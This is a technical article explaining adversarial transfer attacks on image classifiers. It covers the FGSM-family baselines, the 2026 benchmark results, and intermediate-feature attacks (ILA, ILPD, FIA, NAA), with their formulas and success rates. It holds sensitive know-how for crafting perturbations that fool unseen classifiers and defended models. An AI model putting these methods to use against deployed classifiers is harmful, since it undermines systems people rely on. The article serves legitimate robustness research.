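# Why intermediate-feature attacks transfer: skip connections, batch normalisation and other model components

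## What a transfer attack is and which parts of a network it can use

An adversarial example is an input, most often a photograph, that someone has altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that a machine-learning classifier gets wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such inputs in neural networks in 2014, and found that one altered image often fools several networks with different architectures, trained on different parts of the data. Researchers now call this transfer, and in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) called it the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples.

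In a transfer attack, the attacker makes an adversarial example on a surrogate model, a network whose weights they have, and then tries it on a target model they cannot inspect. The attack often fails, and researchers have proposed many methods to raise its success rate. Some of these methods manipulate the surrogate's hidden layers, skip connections or normalisation layers. There are several competing explanations for why manipulating one network's internals should help against a different network.

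### The attacker's position

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture, weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, they have no access to the weights or gradients of the target, the network they want to fool. Some black-box attackers can still query the target and use the scores or labels it returns to adjust their next attempt. A pure transfer attacker gets no such feedback. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, rate this the hardest setting and give the example of a malware author who cannot query the victim's malware filter before sending the file. A transfer attack uses white-box access to another network, the surrogate, to make inputs meant to fool the target.

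Attackers also have different goals. Let $F$ be a classifier, $x$ an image and $y$ its true label. An untargeted attack looks for an altered image $x'$ that gets any wrong label, $F(x') \neq y$, while a targeted attack looks for one that gets a particular wrong label $y^*$, so that $F(x') = y^*$.

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much the altered image $x'$ may differ from the original $x$. The usual rule, $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, allows every pixel value to change by up to $\varepsilon$. The usual budget is 16 on a 0 to 255 scale, or 16/255 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) kept $\varepsilon$ at or below 16 in its camera experiments because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

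### Three baseline attacks

Nearly every method in this field modifies one of three simple procedures. All three use the loss $J(x, y)$, usually the negative log-probability that the network gives to the true class. An attack changes the image to raise this loss, which training lowers by changing the weights.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow's paper, takes a single step. Close to $x$ the loss is roughly linear, so adding a small perturbation $\eta$ changes it by about $\eta \cdot \nabla_x J$. If no entry of $\eta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, that product is largest when every entry uses its full allowance in the direction of the gradient's sign:

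$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Tiny changes to the inputs are enough because their effects add up. For a linear unit with $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the perturbation shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even when $\varepsilon$ is fixed. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on logistic regression, where the linear approximation is exact. Their model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, which rose to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on pixels between 0 and 1.

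In a deep network the approximation holds only near the starting point, and 16/255 can be too far. Kurakin and colleagues therefore split the move into small steps and recomputed the gradient at each one. This is the iterative version, I-FGSM:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

The clipping function keeps every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and inside the valid range. A common step size for $T$ steps is $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) calls the same loop projected gradient descent (PGD) when it begins from a random starting point.

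Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running memory of past gradients, which gives MI-FGSM:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

Here $g_0 = 0$, and the division puts the gradients on a common scale, since their size varies considerably from step to step. Setting the decay factor $\mu$ to 0 gives I-FGSM. At $\mu = 1$ the memory is a plain sum of all the normalised gradients so far, and transfer peaked near this value in their tests. The targeted form of each attack replaces $y$ with $y^*$ and steps down the gradient.

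### Overfitting to the surrogate

More steps make an attack stronger on the surrogate but, without momentum, weaker on other models. The cleanest figures are in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (the 2026 transfer benchmark), for which Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reran more than a hundred transfer attacks under one protocol. These are their success rates for the three baselines with ResNet-50, a standard residual network, as the surrogate. The last row is calculated from their figures.

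| Model under attack | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 49.2% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 57.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 37.4% |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 11.9% | 7.5% | 14.5% |
| Average of all 13 columns | 30.3% | 27.7% | 38.3% |
| Average without ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 21.7% | 33.1% |

I-FGSM fools the network its images were made on almost every time, but it fools the transformer only one time in thirteen. FGSM fools ResNet-50 on only about half of the images, but has a higher success rate than I-FGSM in all twelve other columns.

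This is usually called overfitting. Dong and colleagues compare the adversarial example to a model being trained, the surrogate to its training data, and the unseen networks to the test set. An overfitted perturbation raises the surrogate's loss by exploiting quirks that other networks do not share. In their account, two networks draw similar decision boundaries around an image, but each also has small regions where only it is wrong, and greedily increasing one network's loss tends to move the image into one of that network's regions.

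Their experiments are consistent with this explanation. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, I-FGSM's success against other networks fell gradually as the number of steps rose from 1 to 10, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. At 10 steps, I-FGSM fooled the related Inception-v4 on 22.8% of images and MI-FGSM on 48.8%; single-step FGSM reached 28.2%. They also found that successive steps pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without, which would help the attack climb past a pocket. But they note that steadier steps also cancel out less, so the perturbation has a larger $L_2$ norm (overall length) even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, and this alone may make it transfer better. The similarity in step directions is therefore consistent with both explanations.

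### How the benchmark counts

The benchmark uses 1,000 ImageNet-style images at 224 by 224 pixels, $\varepsilon = 16/255$, a step size of 1.6/255 and 10 steps. The surrogate is ResNet-50 unless a method needs a different one. Attacks that change the loss or the surrogate run on top of MI-FGSM by default, so their baseline is MI-FGSM's average of 38.3%.

Each average covers thirteen columns. Four are convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four are transformers or near relatives (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The remaining five are defences: a model trained on adversarial examples, randomised smoothing, and the input-cleaning methods HGD, NRP and DiffPure. Including ResNet-50, which is the surrogate, inflates the average of any attack that is strong on its own network. The effect is largest for I-FGSM, whose average falls by six points without that column.

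Two of the defence columns barely differ across the three baselines. The adversarially trained model misclassifies 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% of images, and randomised smoothing misclassifies 26.8%, 26.2% and 27.4%. The benchmark counts an attack as successful whenever the target's output differs from the true label, even if the target would have misclassified the unmodified image. Such images probably account for much of the error in these two columns. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing only images that their models classified correctly before any attack.

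Targeted attacks do far worse, even with 300 steps. BSR, an attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image before each gradient computation, averages 74.0% when untargeted and 23.6% when targeted.

Wang and colleagues warn that ranking attacks across the categories in their tables may be misleading, because attacks from different categories can often be combined. They recommend comparing attacks within one category, having found papers that reported an input-transforming attack outperforming baselines that only adjust the gradient. They also recommend the newer ResNet weights in torchvision, the standard PyTorch library of vision models, which were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. "ResNet-50" in an older paper may therefore well have the same layers as "ResNet-50" in the benchmark but different weights. Finally, they ask researchers to save adversarial images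 as ordinary files before testing them, because a real target would not receive unrounded decimal pixel values.

Attacks run for the same number of steps can also require different amounts of computation, because many recent attacks compute several gradients per step. Suya and colleagues showed that some attacks reach higher success rates when each attack gets the same running time instead of the same number of steps.

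### Between the pixels and the class scores

A classifier applies its layers in order, and each hidden layer outputs an array of numbers called activations, or intermediate features. In a convolutional network, these form channels, each of which maps how strongly some pattern appears at every position in the image. Attackers target intermediate features on the hunch that different networks share the patterns in a hidden layer more than they share the final class scores.

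In a residual network the layers come in blocks. A residual block takes an input $z$ and outputs

$$z + f(z)$$

where the residual module $f$ is a short stack of layers and the skip connection carries $z$ around it unchanged. In the simplest version $f$ is two linear layers with a ReLU between them, an activation function that lets positive values through and turns negative ones into zero. The gradient needed for an attack travels through the block in the opposite direction, where it meets the factor $I + \partial f/\partial z$. The identity matrix $I$ belongs to the skip connection and the other term to the residual module, so an attacker can in principle weight the two routes differently.

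Batch normalisation (BN) is a layer that Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training; their image classifier reached its old accuracy in 14 times fewer steps. It behaves differently in training and in use. During training the layer takes the values $x_1, \dots, x_m$ of one activation over a small batch of images, computes their mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$, and outputs

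$$y_i = \gamma \cdot \frac{x_i - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + c}} + \beta$$

with a small constant $c$ that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ along with its other weights. In convolutional layers the mean and variance run over all positions in a channel as well as all images in the batch. One image's activations thus depend on which other images happen to share its batch.

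Once training ends, Ioffe and Szegedy replace the batch statistics with stored averages $\mathrm{E}[x]$ and $\mathrm{Var}[x]$:

$$y = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + c}} \cdot x + \left(\beta - \frac{\gamma\,\mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + c}}\right)$$

Everything here except $x$ is now a constant, so the layer multiplies $x$ by one fixed number and adds another. Where the layer directly follows a linear layer, one can fold it into that layer's weights and delete it without changing any output or input gradient. An attacker normally runs the surrogate in this frozen state, so any difference in transfer between surrogates trained with and without BN has to come from the weights and stored averages that training produced.

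The main alternatives to batch normalisation compute their statistics from one image at a time. Layer normalisation pools all the image's channels, instance normalisation treats each channel separately, and group normalisation pools channels in small groups. All three behave the same way in training and in use.

### Robust and non-robust features

The word "feature" has a second, more abstract sense in this literature. For Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a feature is any function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. How furry the image looks would be one. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

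$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot \phi(x)] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if some agreement survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot \phi(x + \delta)\Big] \ge r \quad \text{for some } r > 0$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition, with $\rho$ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every $r \ge 0$. Suppose a feature's average agreement with the label is 0.3. If the attacker can push it by at most 0.1 on any image, the average stays at 0.2 or above and the feature is robust. If the attacker can push it by 0.5 on every image, the average falls to −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong class.

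The shape of a dog's ears is plausibly a robust feature, because changing each pixel by 16 levels leaves that shape intact. A non-robust feature could be a faint texture that people wouldn't notice but that is more common in photographs of cats. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features may be more ordinary than this, responding to small, informative parts of what people already look at, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose.

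Standard training rewards features only for being useful, so a network learns both robust and non-robust features. To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images slightly until a network assigned them to another class, relabelled them with that class, and trained a new network on the result. Every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network still classified ordinary test images with good accuracy. From this they argued that perturbations transfer because two networks are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one network also reverses them in the other.

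They did not claim that all adversarial examples work this way, and cited a construction by Preetum Nakkiran that uses no non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. These blind spots seem similar to the pockets in which I-FGSM gets stuck. If they are the same thing, which is conjecture, an attack that overfits to the surrogate is exploiting bugs when it could have used features that other models share.

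### Where a component can enter the attack

Write the I-FGSM step once more with the surrogate's weights $\theta$ made explicit:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y; \theta))\}$$

A component can affect transfer through the objective $J$, the gradient $\nabla_x$ or the surrogate's weights $\theta$. An attacker can change the objective from producing a wrong class score to, for example, moving hidden activations as far as possible from those of the clean image. Changing the backward pass alters the gradient that reaches the pixels but not the surrogate's outputs. The Skip Gradient Method does this by letting more of the gradient through the skip connections. An attacker can also keep the procedure and use a surrogate with different weights. Batch normalisation falls in this last category because training with it is claimed to push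 a network towards non-robust features.

Published catalogues group these attacks a little differently. Wang and colleagues put attacks on intermediate features under "advanced objective function", and skip-gradient attacks under "model-related", along with methods that retrain the surrogate. Suya and colleagues put attacks on intermediate features under "better loss functions", and changes to architecture, activation functions and training strategy under "surrogate refinement". Both catalogues group changes to the backward pass with changes to the weights. These are quite different experiments, because changing the backward pass leaves the surrogate computing the same function, while retraining replaces that function.

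Some methods fit more than one category. The benchmark lists ILPD as an objective-function attack and describes it as mixing the intermediate features of clean and adversarial images. It lists DHF as a model-related attack, although DHF also mixes the adversarial image's features with clean ones while computing the gradient. Following the advice to compare attacks only within a category would mean not comparing these two, even though they have more in common with each other than with most attacks in their own categories.

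## Attacks that disturb intermediate features

An attack on intermediate features keeps the update rule, budget and clipping of I-FGSM or MI-FGSM, but follows the gradient of a quantity computed at a hidden layer of the surrogate. Write $h(x)$ for all the activations at the chosen layer, strung out into one long vector, and $g$ for the rest of the network, so that $g(h(x))$ gives the class scores. At the end of the second of ResNet-50's four stages, this vector has 401,408 entries. Changing the image from $x$ to $x'$ moves it by a displacement

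$$d = h(x') - h(x)$$

and the attacks differ mainly in the displacement they look for.

### Moving away from the clean image or towards another

Wen Zhou and colleagues proposed Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (TAP) in 2018. According to the 2026 transfer benchmark by Xiaosen Wang and colleagues, TAP adds two terms to the attack's objective. The first is the distance between the clean and adversarial features at every layer. The second is the size of the perturbation after blurring with a fixed kernel, which favours smooth perturbations because blurring cancels pixel-level noise.

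The Activation Attack, which Nathan Inkawhich and colleagues published in 2019, needs a second image $z$, normally from the target class. It reduces the distance between $h(x')$ and $h(z)$, so the features of a dog photograph might move towards those of a particular cat photograph. This gives the attack a definite direction, but the result depends on which image the attacker picks. TAP needs no second image, but its distance term ignores direction, so a displacement that strengthens the network's evidence for "dog" counts as much as an equally long one that weakens it.

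### The Intermediate Level Attack

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, found a way to get a direction without a second image. Their Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) takes it from an ordinary attack:

1. Run an attack such as I-FGSM on the surrogate for ten steps, and call the result $\hat{x}$.
2. Record how far it moved the features at layer $l$. This displacement, $v = h(\hat{x}) - h(x)$, is the guide.
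3. Return to the clean image and run ten steps of a second attack, which looks for an $x'$ whose displacement $d$ reaches as far as possible along $v$.

The second attack minimises the projection loss, ILAP:

$$L_{\mathrm{ILAP}} = -\,d \cdot v$$

The projection of $d$ on $v$ is $d \cdot v / \|v\|$. Since $v$ stays fixed, minimising the loss maximises the projection.

Suppose the layer has only two activations and the guide is (3, 1). The displacements (4, 1) and (1, 4) both have length $\sqrt{17}$, about 4.1, so an attack that only measures distance from the clean features would rate them the same. Their dot products with the guide are 13 and 7. Dividing by the guide's length, $\sqrt{10}$, gives projections of about 4.1 and 2.2, so ILAP favours (4, 1).

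Huang and colleagues used the direction found by the first attack as a guide because that attack's images fool other networks far more often than random noise does, but they did not expect that direction to be the best for transfer. They turned to a hidden layer because the budget limits a perturbation's size in pixels but does not directly limit its size in feature space. Two perturbations that look equally faint can move the features by very different amounts.

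ILAP can also gain length by giving up direction. The displacement (6, −4) has a dot product of 14 with the guide, which beats (4, 1), although it points 52 degrees away from the guide. A second version of the loss, ILAF, separates length from direction so that the attacker can balance them:

$$L_{\mathrm{ILAF}} = -\,\alpha\,\frac{\|d\|}{\|v\|} \;-\; \frac{d \cdot v}{\|d\|\,\|v\|}$$

The first term rewards a long displacement, and the second is the cosine of its angle to the guide. In the example, (4, 1) scores higher for any $\alpha$ below about 0.39, and (6, −4) scores higher for any $\alpha$ above it. With the best $\alpha$ for each target, ILAF lowered the targets' accuracy by only about one more point. The best $\alpha$ also differed between targets, so it is hard to set for a network the attacker has never seen.

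Huang and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, with a budget of 0.015 on a 0 to 1 scale. They ran the ordinary attack either alone for 20 steps or for 10 steps followed by 10 steps of ILAP. These are the accuracies of three target models after the attacks, with ResNet18 as the surrogate. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Target | I-FGSM alone | I-FGSM, then ILAP | MI-FGSM alone | MI-FGSM, then ILAP |
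|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet18 | 44.4% | 27.5% | 33.8% | 30.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 45.8% | 27.7% | 35.1% | 30.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 58.6% | 35.8% | 45.1% | 37.7% |

ILAP improves on I-FGSM by 17 to 23 points but on MI-FGSM by only 3 to 7. MI-FGSM, which adds momentum, is the better attack by itself but a worse guide for ILAP. Much of ILA's apparent gain therefore depends on which baseline it is compared with.

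The ImageNet experiments used Inception-v3 as the surrogate, 5,000 images and a budget of 0.06, close to the usual 16/255. TAP left Inception-v4 with 21.5% accuracy, and adding ILAP reduced this to 16.3%. Adding ILAP to DI²-FGSM, which randomly resizes and pads the image, reduced accuracy from 50.2% to 26.7%. The researchers wrote their own version of TAP because no code was available.

### Choosing the layer without a target

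ILA works at one layer, and the attacker has to choose it without seeing any target's response. Huang and colleagues found a rule that needs only the surrogate. They ran ILAP once for each candidate layer. For each run they then went through the whole network and computed, at every layer $k$, the ratio

$$\frac{\|d_k\|}{\|v_k\|}$$

of the second attack's displacement to the first attack's. A ratio of 2 means that ILAP moved the features at that layer twice as far as the guide attack did. Plotting the ratio against depth gives one curve per run. Runs aimed at early or middle layers produce a peak in the curve, while runs aimed at the last layers do not. The rule is to choose the latest layer that still produces a peak.

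For ResNet18, this was the third of its four residual stages. With I-FGSM as the guide attack, the rule found the best layer for three of the four surrogates. For GoogLeNet, it chose a later layer than the best one, and the result was about one point worse. Attacking the chosen layer also made the attack weaker on the surrogate. ResNet18 kept 7.6% accuracy, compared with 3.3% under plain I-FGSM. Attacks on the last layers fooled ResNet18 best, so an attacker who chose the layer by the surrogate's own errors would have gone too deep.

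### Using the whole path of the first attack

A ten-step attack produces ten altered images, and ILA uses only the last. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, used all of them. For every step $t$ of the first attack they recorded the displacement $d_t$ and the classification loss $J_t$, and then fitted a linear model that predicts the loss from the displacement:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \sum_{t=0}^{p} \left(w \cdot d_t - J_t\right)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

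The second attack maximises $d \cdot w^*$, so the fitted weights take the place of ILA's guide.

The regression fits hundreds of thousands of weights to only eleven data points, so the penalty $\lambda$ largely determines the solution. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction of $w^*$ approaches that of $\sum_t J_t d_t$, the sum of the displacements weighted by their losses. Li and colleagues found that this limit performed almost as well as the best finite value, 79.38% against 79.55% on CIFAR-100, and used it from then on because it avoids inverting a matrix. With only the final displacement, the formula reduces to ILA.

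Li and colleagues also scaled each displacement to length 1 before combining them, because the raw lengths ranged from nearly 0 to over 100. Both their method and ILA worked better with guides from a 10-step I-FGSM run than from a 100-step run. They attributed this to less overfitting in the shorter run and to the later steps of the longer run being nearly identical.

The ImageNet test used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ten other convolutional networks as targets and a perturbation budget of 0.03, about half the usual size. The attack's second stage ran for 100 steps. The results are average success rates, so higher numbers now mean a stronger attack.

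| First attack | Alone | With ILA | With the regression variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 25.3% | 56.5% | 60.4% |
| PGD | 29.0% | 57.6% | 60.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 34.9% | 54.4% | 57.5% |
| TAP | 42.9% | 62.9% | 64.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from having a second stage, and the regression variant adds one to four points to ILA. At a budget of 0.1 there is almost no difference between the two, with averages of 94.9% and 95.1%. MI-FGSM again makes a worse guide than I-FGSM, although it transfers better by itself. Mixing guides from I-FGSM and PGD raised the average to 62.8%, which fits the idea that variety among the guides helps.

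### Intermediate-level perturbation decay

In the earlier example, the displacement (6, −4) had a larger projection onto the guide than (4, 1) but pointed much further away from the guide's direction. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, tested whether this kind of drift weakens the attack. Their surrogate was a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, and their target shared its early layers, so the two networks differed only in $g$. ILA's displacements stayed fairly close to the guide's direction, with a cosine of about 0.90, but they raised the target's loss less than shorter displacements that pointed exactly along the guide.

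Forcing $d$ to lie along $v$ would not solve the problem. The first stage fixes $v$ before the second begins, and there may be no image within the budget whose features lie further out in exactly that direction. Their method, intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD), therefore drops the two stages and looks for direction and length together:

$$\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; J\!\left(g\!\left(h(x) + \frac{d}{\gamma}\right),\, y\right)$$

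At each step the attack computes the displacement, divides it by a factor $\gamma$, adds it to the clean activation and passes the sum to the surrogate's later layers. If an activation is 2.0 on the clean image and 5.0 on the altered one, and $\gamma = 10$, the later layers receive 2.3. The attack therefore has to raise the surrogate's loss with a tenth of the displacement. When the target model processes the altered image, the displacement is not reduced.

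The shrunken displacement $d/\gamma$ has the same role as ILA's guide. The full displacement $d$ points in the same direction by construction and is $\gamma$ times as long. An image within the budget can certainly produce $d$, because the attack has just computed it from such an image. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the ordinary attack. Because $g$ is not linear, a displacement ten times as long does not guarantee a loss ten times as high. The main experiments stopped at $\gamma = 10$, which was the best value tried on ImageNet, while about 3.3 worked best on CIFAR-10.

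In the shared-layer experiment, ILPD raised the target's loss to 4.54, compared with 4.08 for ILA, even though ILPD moved the features less. This is evidence against the simplest account of these attacks, that moving the features further is always better. Li and colleagues found in 2020 that larger displacements generally went with better transfer. Both findings can hold if a larger displacement helps only along a useful direction.

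The ImageNet experiments used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 8/255, 100 steps and thirteen target models, including four vision transformers and a differently trained ResNet-50. On average, MI-FGSM fooled the targets on 28.6% of images, ILA++ (a later form of the regression variant) on 47.0%, and ILPD on 57.1%. Transformers were still hard to fool, with ILPD succeeding on 20.4% of images against ViT-B and 26.9% against Swin-B. ILPD also added random noise to the image at every step, to match the random transformations in ILA++ and another competing method, so the noise may explain part of its lead over the plain baselines.

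ILPD depends less on the choice of layer than competing attacks do. Li and colleagues tested it at the stem, which is the first layer group of ResNet-50, and at every residual block after it. Each of the first eleven positions gave an average above 53%. The stem gave 53.1%, which was higher than the average for any competing attack in their comparison.

### Weighting features by importance

ILA runs an attack first to find which direction to move the features. Another group of methods finds the direction from the clean image, by identifying which activations support the correct class.

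Suppose a layer has two activations, with values (2, 1) on the clean image, and the true class's score rises by 0.8 for each unit of the first and falls by 0.5 for each unit of the second. Their combined contribution is $0.8 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1.1$. Moving the activations to (1, 2) lowers it to −0.2, while moving them to (3, 0) raises it to 2.4. Both moves have the same length, so an attack that maximises distance from the clean activations could make either one, although the second helps the network classify the image correctly.

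NRDM (Muzammal Naseer and colleagues, 2018) maximises distance at a single layer and so has this weakness. The Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA, 2019) is meant to avoid it by comparing each activation with the average over all channels at the same position. It lowers activations above that average and raises those below it, on the assumption that strong activations support the correct class.

Zhibo Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, replaced that assumption with a gradient. Let $s_y$ be the score of the true class before the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. The derivative of $s_y$ with respect to an activation estimates how much that activation supports the class, and its sign tells which way to push. Their Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) averages this gradient over $N$ copies of the image, each with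 a random set of pixels blacked out:

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left.\frac{\partial s_y}{\partial h}\right|_{x \odot M_n}$$

Each mask $M_n$ sets a pixel to zero with probability $p_d$ and leaves it alone otherwise, and $C$ scales the sum to length 1. The attack then uses MI-FGSM to minimise

$$L_{\mathrm{FIA}} = \sum_j \bar{\Delta}_j \, h_j(x')$$

which lowers the activations with positive weights and raises those with negative ones. The weights stay fixed throughout.

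Wang and colleagues use masks because the gradient from a single image is noisy, with large values far from the object. Blacking out scattered pixels disturbs fine detail but leaves the object's shape and general texture recognisable. They reasoned that gradients tied to the object would persist from copy to copy, while those tied to the surrogate's quirks would fluctuate and cancel. To test this, they compared an unweighted distance loss, a loss weighted by the clean image's gradient, and one weighted by the averaged gradient. The averaged version worked best against every target, by a wide margin. This shows that averaging helps, but not that the gradients that cancel are specific to the surrogate.

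FIA's standard settings were 30 masked copies of the image, each with 30% of the pixels removed, followed by ten attack steps at $\varepsilon = 16$. It therefore computes about 40 gradients per image, compared with ten for MI-FGSM. The experiments used four surrogates and tested the attacks on seven ordinary convolutional networks and five adversarially trained ones. Some of the success rates on ordinary targets were as follows:

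| Surrogate and target | MI-FGSM | NRDM | FDA | FIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 | 41.6% | 60.3% | 42.4% | 83.5% |
| Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 | 33.1% | 42.6% | 29.6% | 70.4% |
| ResNet-152 to Inception-v3 | 57.2% | 64.5% | 60.7% | 85.3% |
| ResNet-152 to VGG-16 | 72.8% | 79.3% | 75.0% | 91.5% |
| VGG-16 to Inception-v3 | 80.3% | 73.6% | 76.1% | 95.7% |

FIA performs far better than the other attacks in every row. NRDM and FDA do worse than MI-FGSM when VGG-16 is the surrogate, so disturbing a hidden layer is evidently not enough by itself to beat MI-FGSM. FIA images made on the ordinary Inception-v3 also fooled the adversarially trained Inception-v3 54.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for MI-FGSM.

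Two of the choices behind these results would be difficult for a real attacker. Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the pixels when attacking ordinary targets but 10% when attacking defended ones, and a transfer attacker may not know which kind they face. Wang and colleagues also tried a few layers from the middle of each surrogate and kept the one that gave the best results: the block Mixed_5b in Inception-v3, the third convolution of VGG-16's third group and the end of ResNet-152's second stage. ILA's rule for choosing a layer, by contrast, uses no results from targets.

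### Neuron attribution

A gradient measures the effect of a small change, so it can understate an activation's importance when the network is already confident and the class score has levelled off. The gradient may then be close to zero even though removing the activation would lower the score a great deal. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call this saturation in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* and criticise FIA for it. The criticism applies only partly, because FIA takes its gradients at masked copies of the image rather than at the clean image.

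Their remedy, the Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA), adds up the gradient along a path. The path starts at a black image $b$ and brightens steadily into the photograph, passing through $x_\alpha = b + \alpha(x - b)$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. If $s$ is the network's output for the true class, the attribution of neuron $j$ in the chosen layer is

$$A_j = \sum_i (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_j}(x_\alpha)\, \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}(x_\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

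where $i$ runs over the pixels. The first derivative measures how much the output depends on the neuron, and the second how much the neuron depends on the pixel. The attributions of all the neurons in a layer add up to $s(x) - s(b)$, which is close to $s(x)$ because a black image gives the true class almost no score. Each neuron thus receives a share of the actual output.

Computing this exactly is hopeless, because the second derivative needs a separate gradient for every neuron, close to a million of them at every point on the path. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the two derivatives vary independently along the path, with zero covariance. The average of their product is then the product of their averages. The averaged second part simplifies to the neuron's total change between the black image and the photograph, which leaves

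$$A_j \approx \big(h_j(x) - h_j(b)\big) \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_j}(x_m)$$

with $n$ sample images $x_m$ along the path. This needs one gradient per sample, and they used 30. The attack holds the averaged gradient fixed, puts the altered image $x'$ in place of $x$ in the first factor, and minimises the sum over all neurons.

The assumption is strong. If both derivatives were 1 at one point and 3 at another, the average of their product would be 5, but the product of their averages would be 4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the assumption may even help transfer, because an attack that models how the surrogate's early and late layers work together will overfit to that pairing. Their evidence is that NAA transfers well from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, but we would expect the same result if the assumption had no effect on transfer.

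NAA can weight positive and negative attributions differently, or emphasise large attributions over small ones, but neither adjustment improved on treating all attributions alike. Without these adjustments, NAA is very close to FIA. The black image's activations are constant, so both attacks minimise a weighted sum of the altered image's activations, with fixed weights. The main difference is that FIA computes the weights from randomly masked copies of the original image, while NAA uses darkened copies.

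NAA and FIA perform similarly, at least on ordinary targets. Zhang and colleagues used the same budget and number of steps as FIA, and mostly the same layers. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NAA fooled Inception-v4 on 85.0% of images, FIA on 83.2% and MI-FGSM on 41.1%. Against ResNet-v2-152, the figures were 77.1% for NAA, 71.6% for FIA and 32.7% for MI-FGSM. NAA's lead over FIA was larger, at 50.5% to 36.1%, against an Inception-v3 trained on adversarial examples from several other networks. With ResNet-v2-152 as the surrogate, NAA fooled Inception-v3 on 85.9% of images, the older FDA on 83.9% and FIA on 83.0%. In the FIA experiments, FDA had reached only 60.7% on the same target with an earlier version of the 152-layer ResNet as the surrogate. The ranking of these attacks can therefore change with the surrogate.

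Their layer test on Inception-v3 repeated ILA's pattern. Deep layers were best for fooling the surrogate itself, and middle layers for fooling other networks.

### One vector per image

Subtracting a constant from a loss does not change its gradient, so FIA's loss is equivalent to $\bar{\Delta} \cdot (h(x') - h(x))$, or $\bar{\Delta} \cdot d$. Minimising this maximises the dot product of $d$ with $-\bar{\Delta}$, which is ILA's objective with a different guide. Most of these attacks thus pick one vector in feature space for each image and push the features along it.

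| Attack | Vector that the features follow |
|---|---|
| ILA | Displacement at the end of a first attack |
| Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack | Loss-weighted sum of the displacements at every step of a first attack |
| FIA | Averaged gradient over randomly masked copies, with its sign reversed |
| NAA | Averaged gradient over darkened copies, with its sign reversed |

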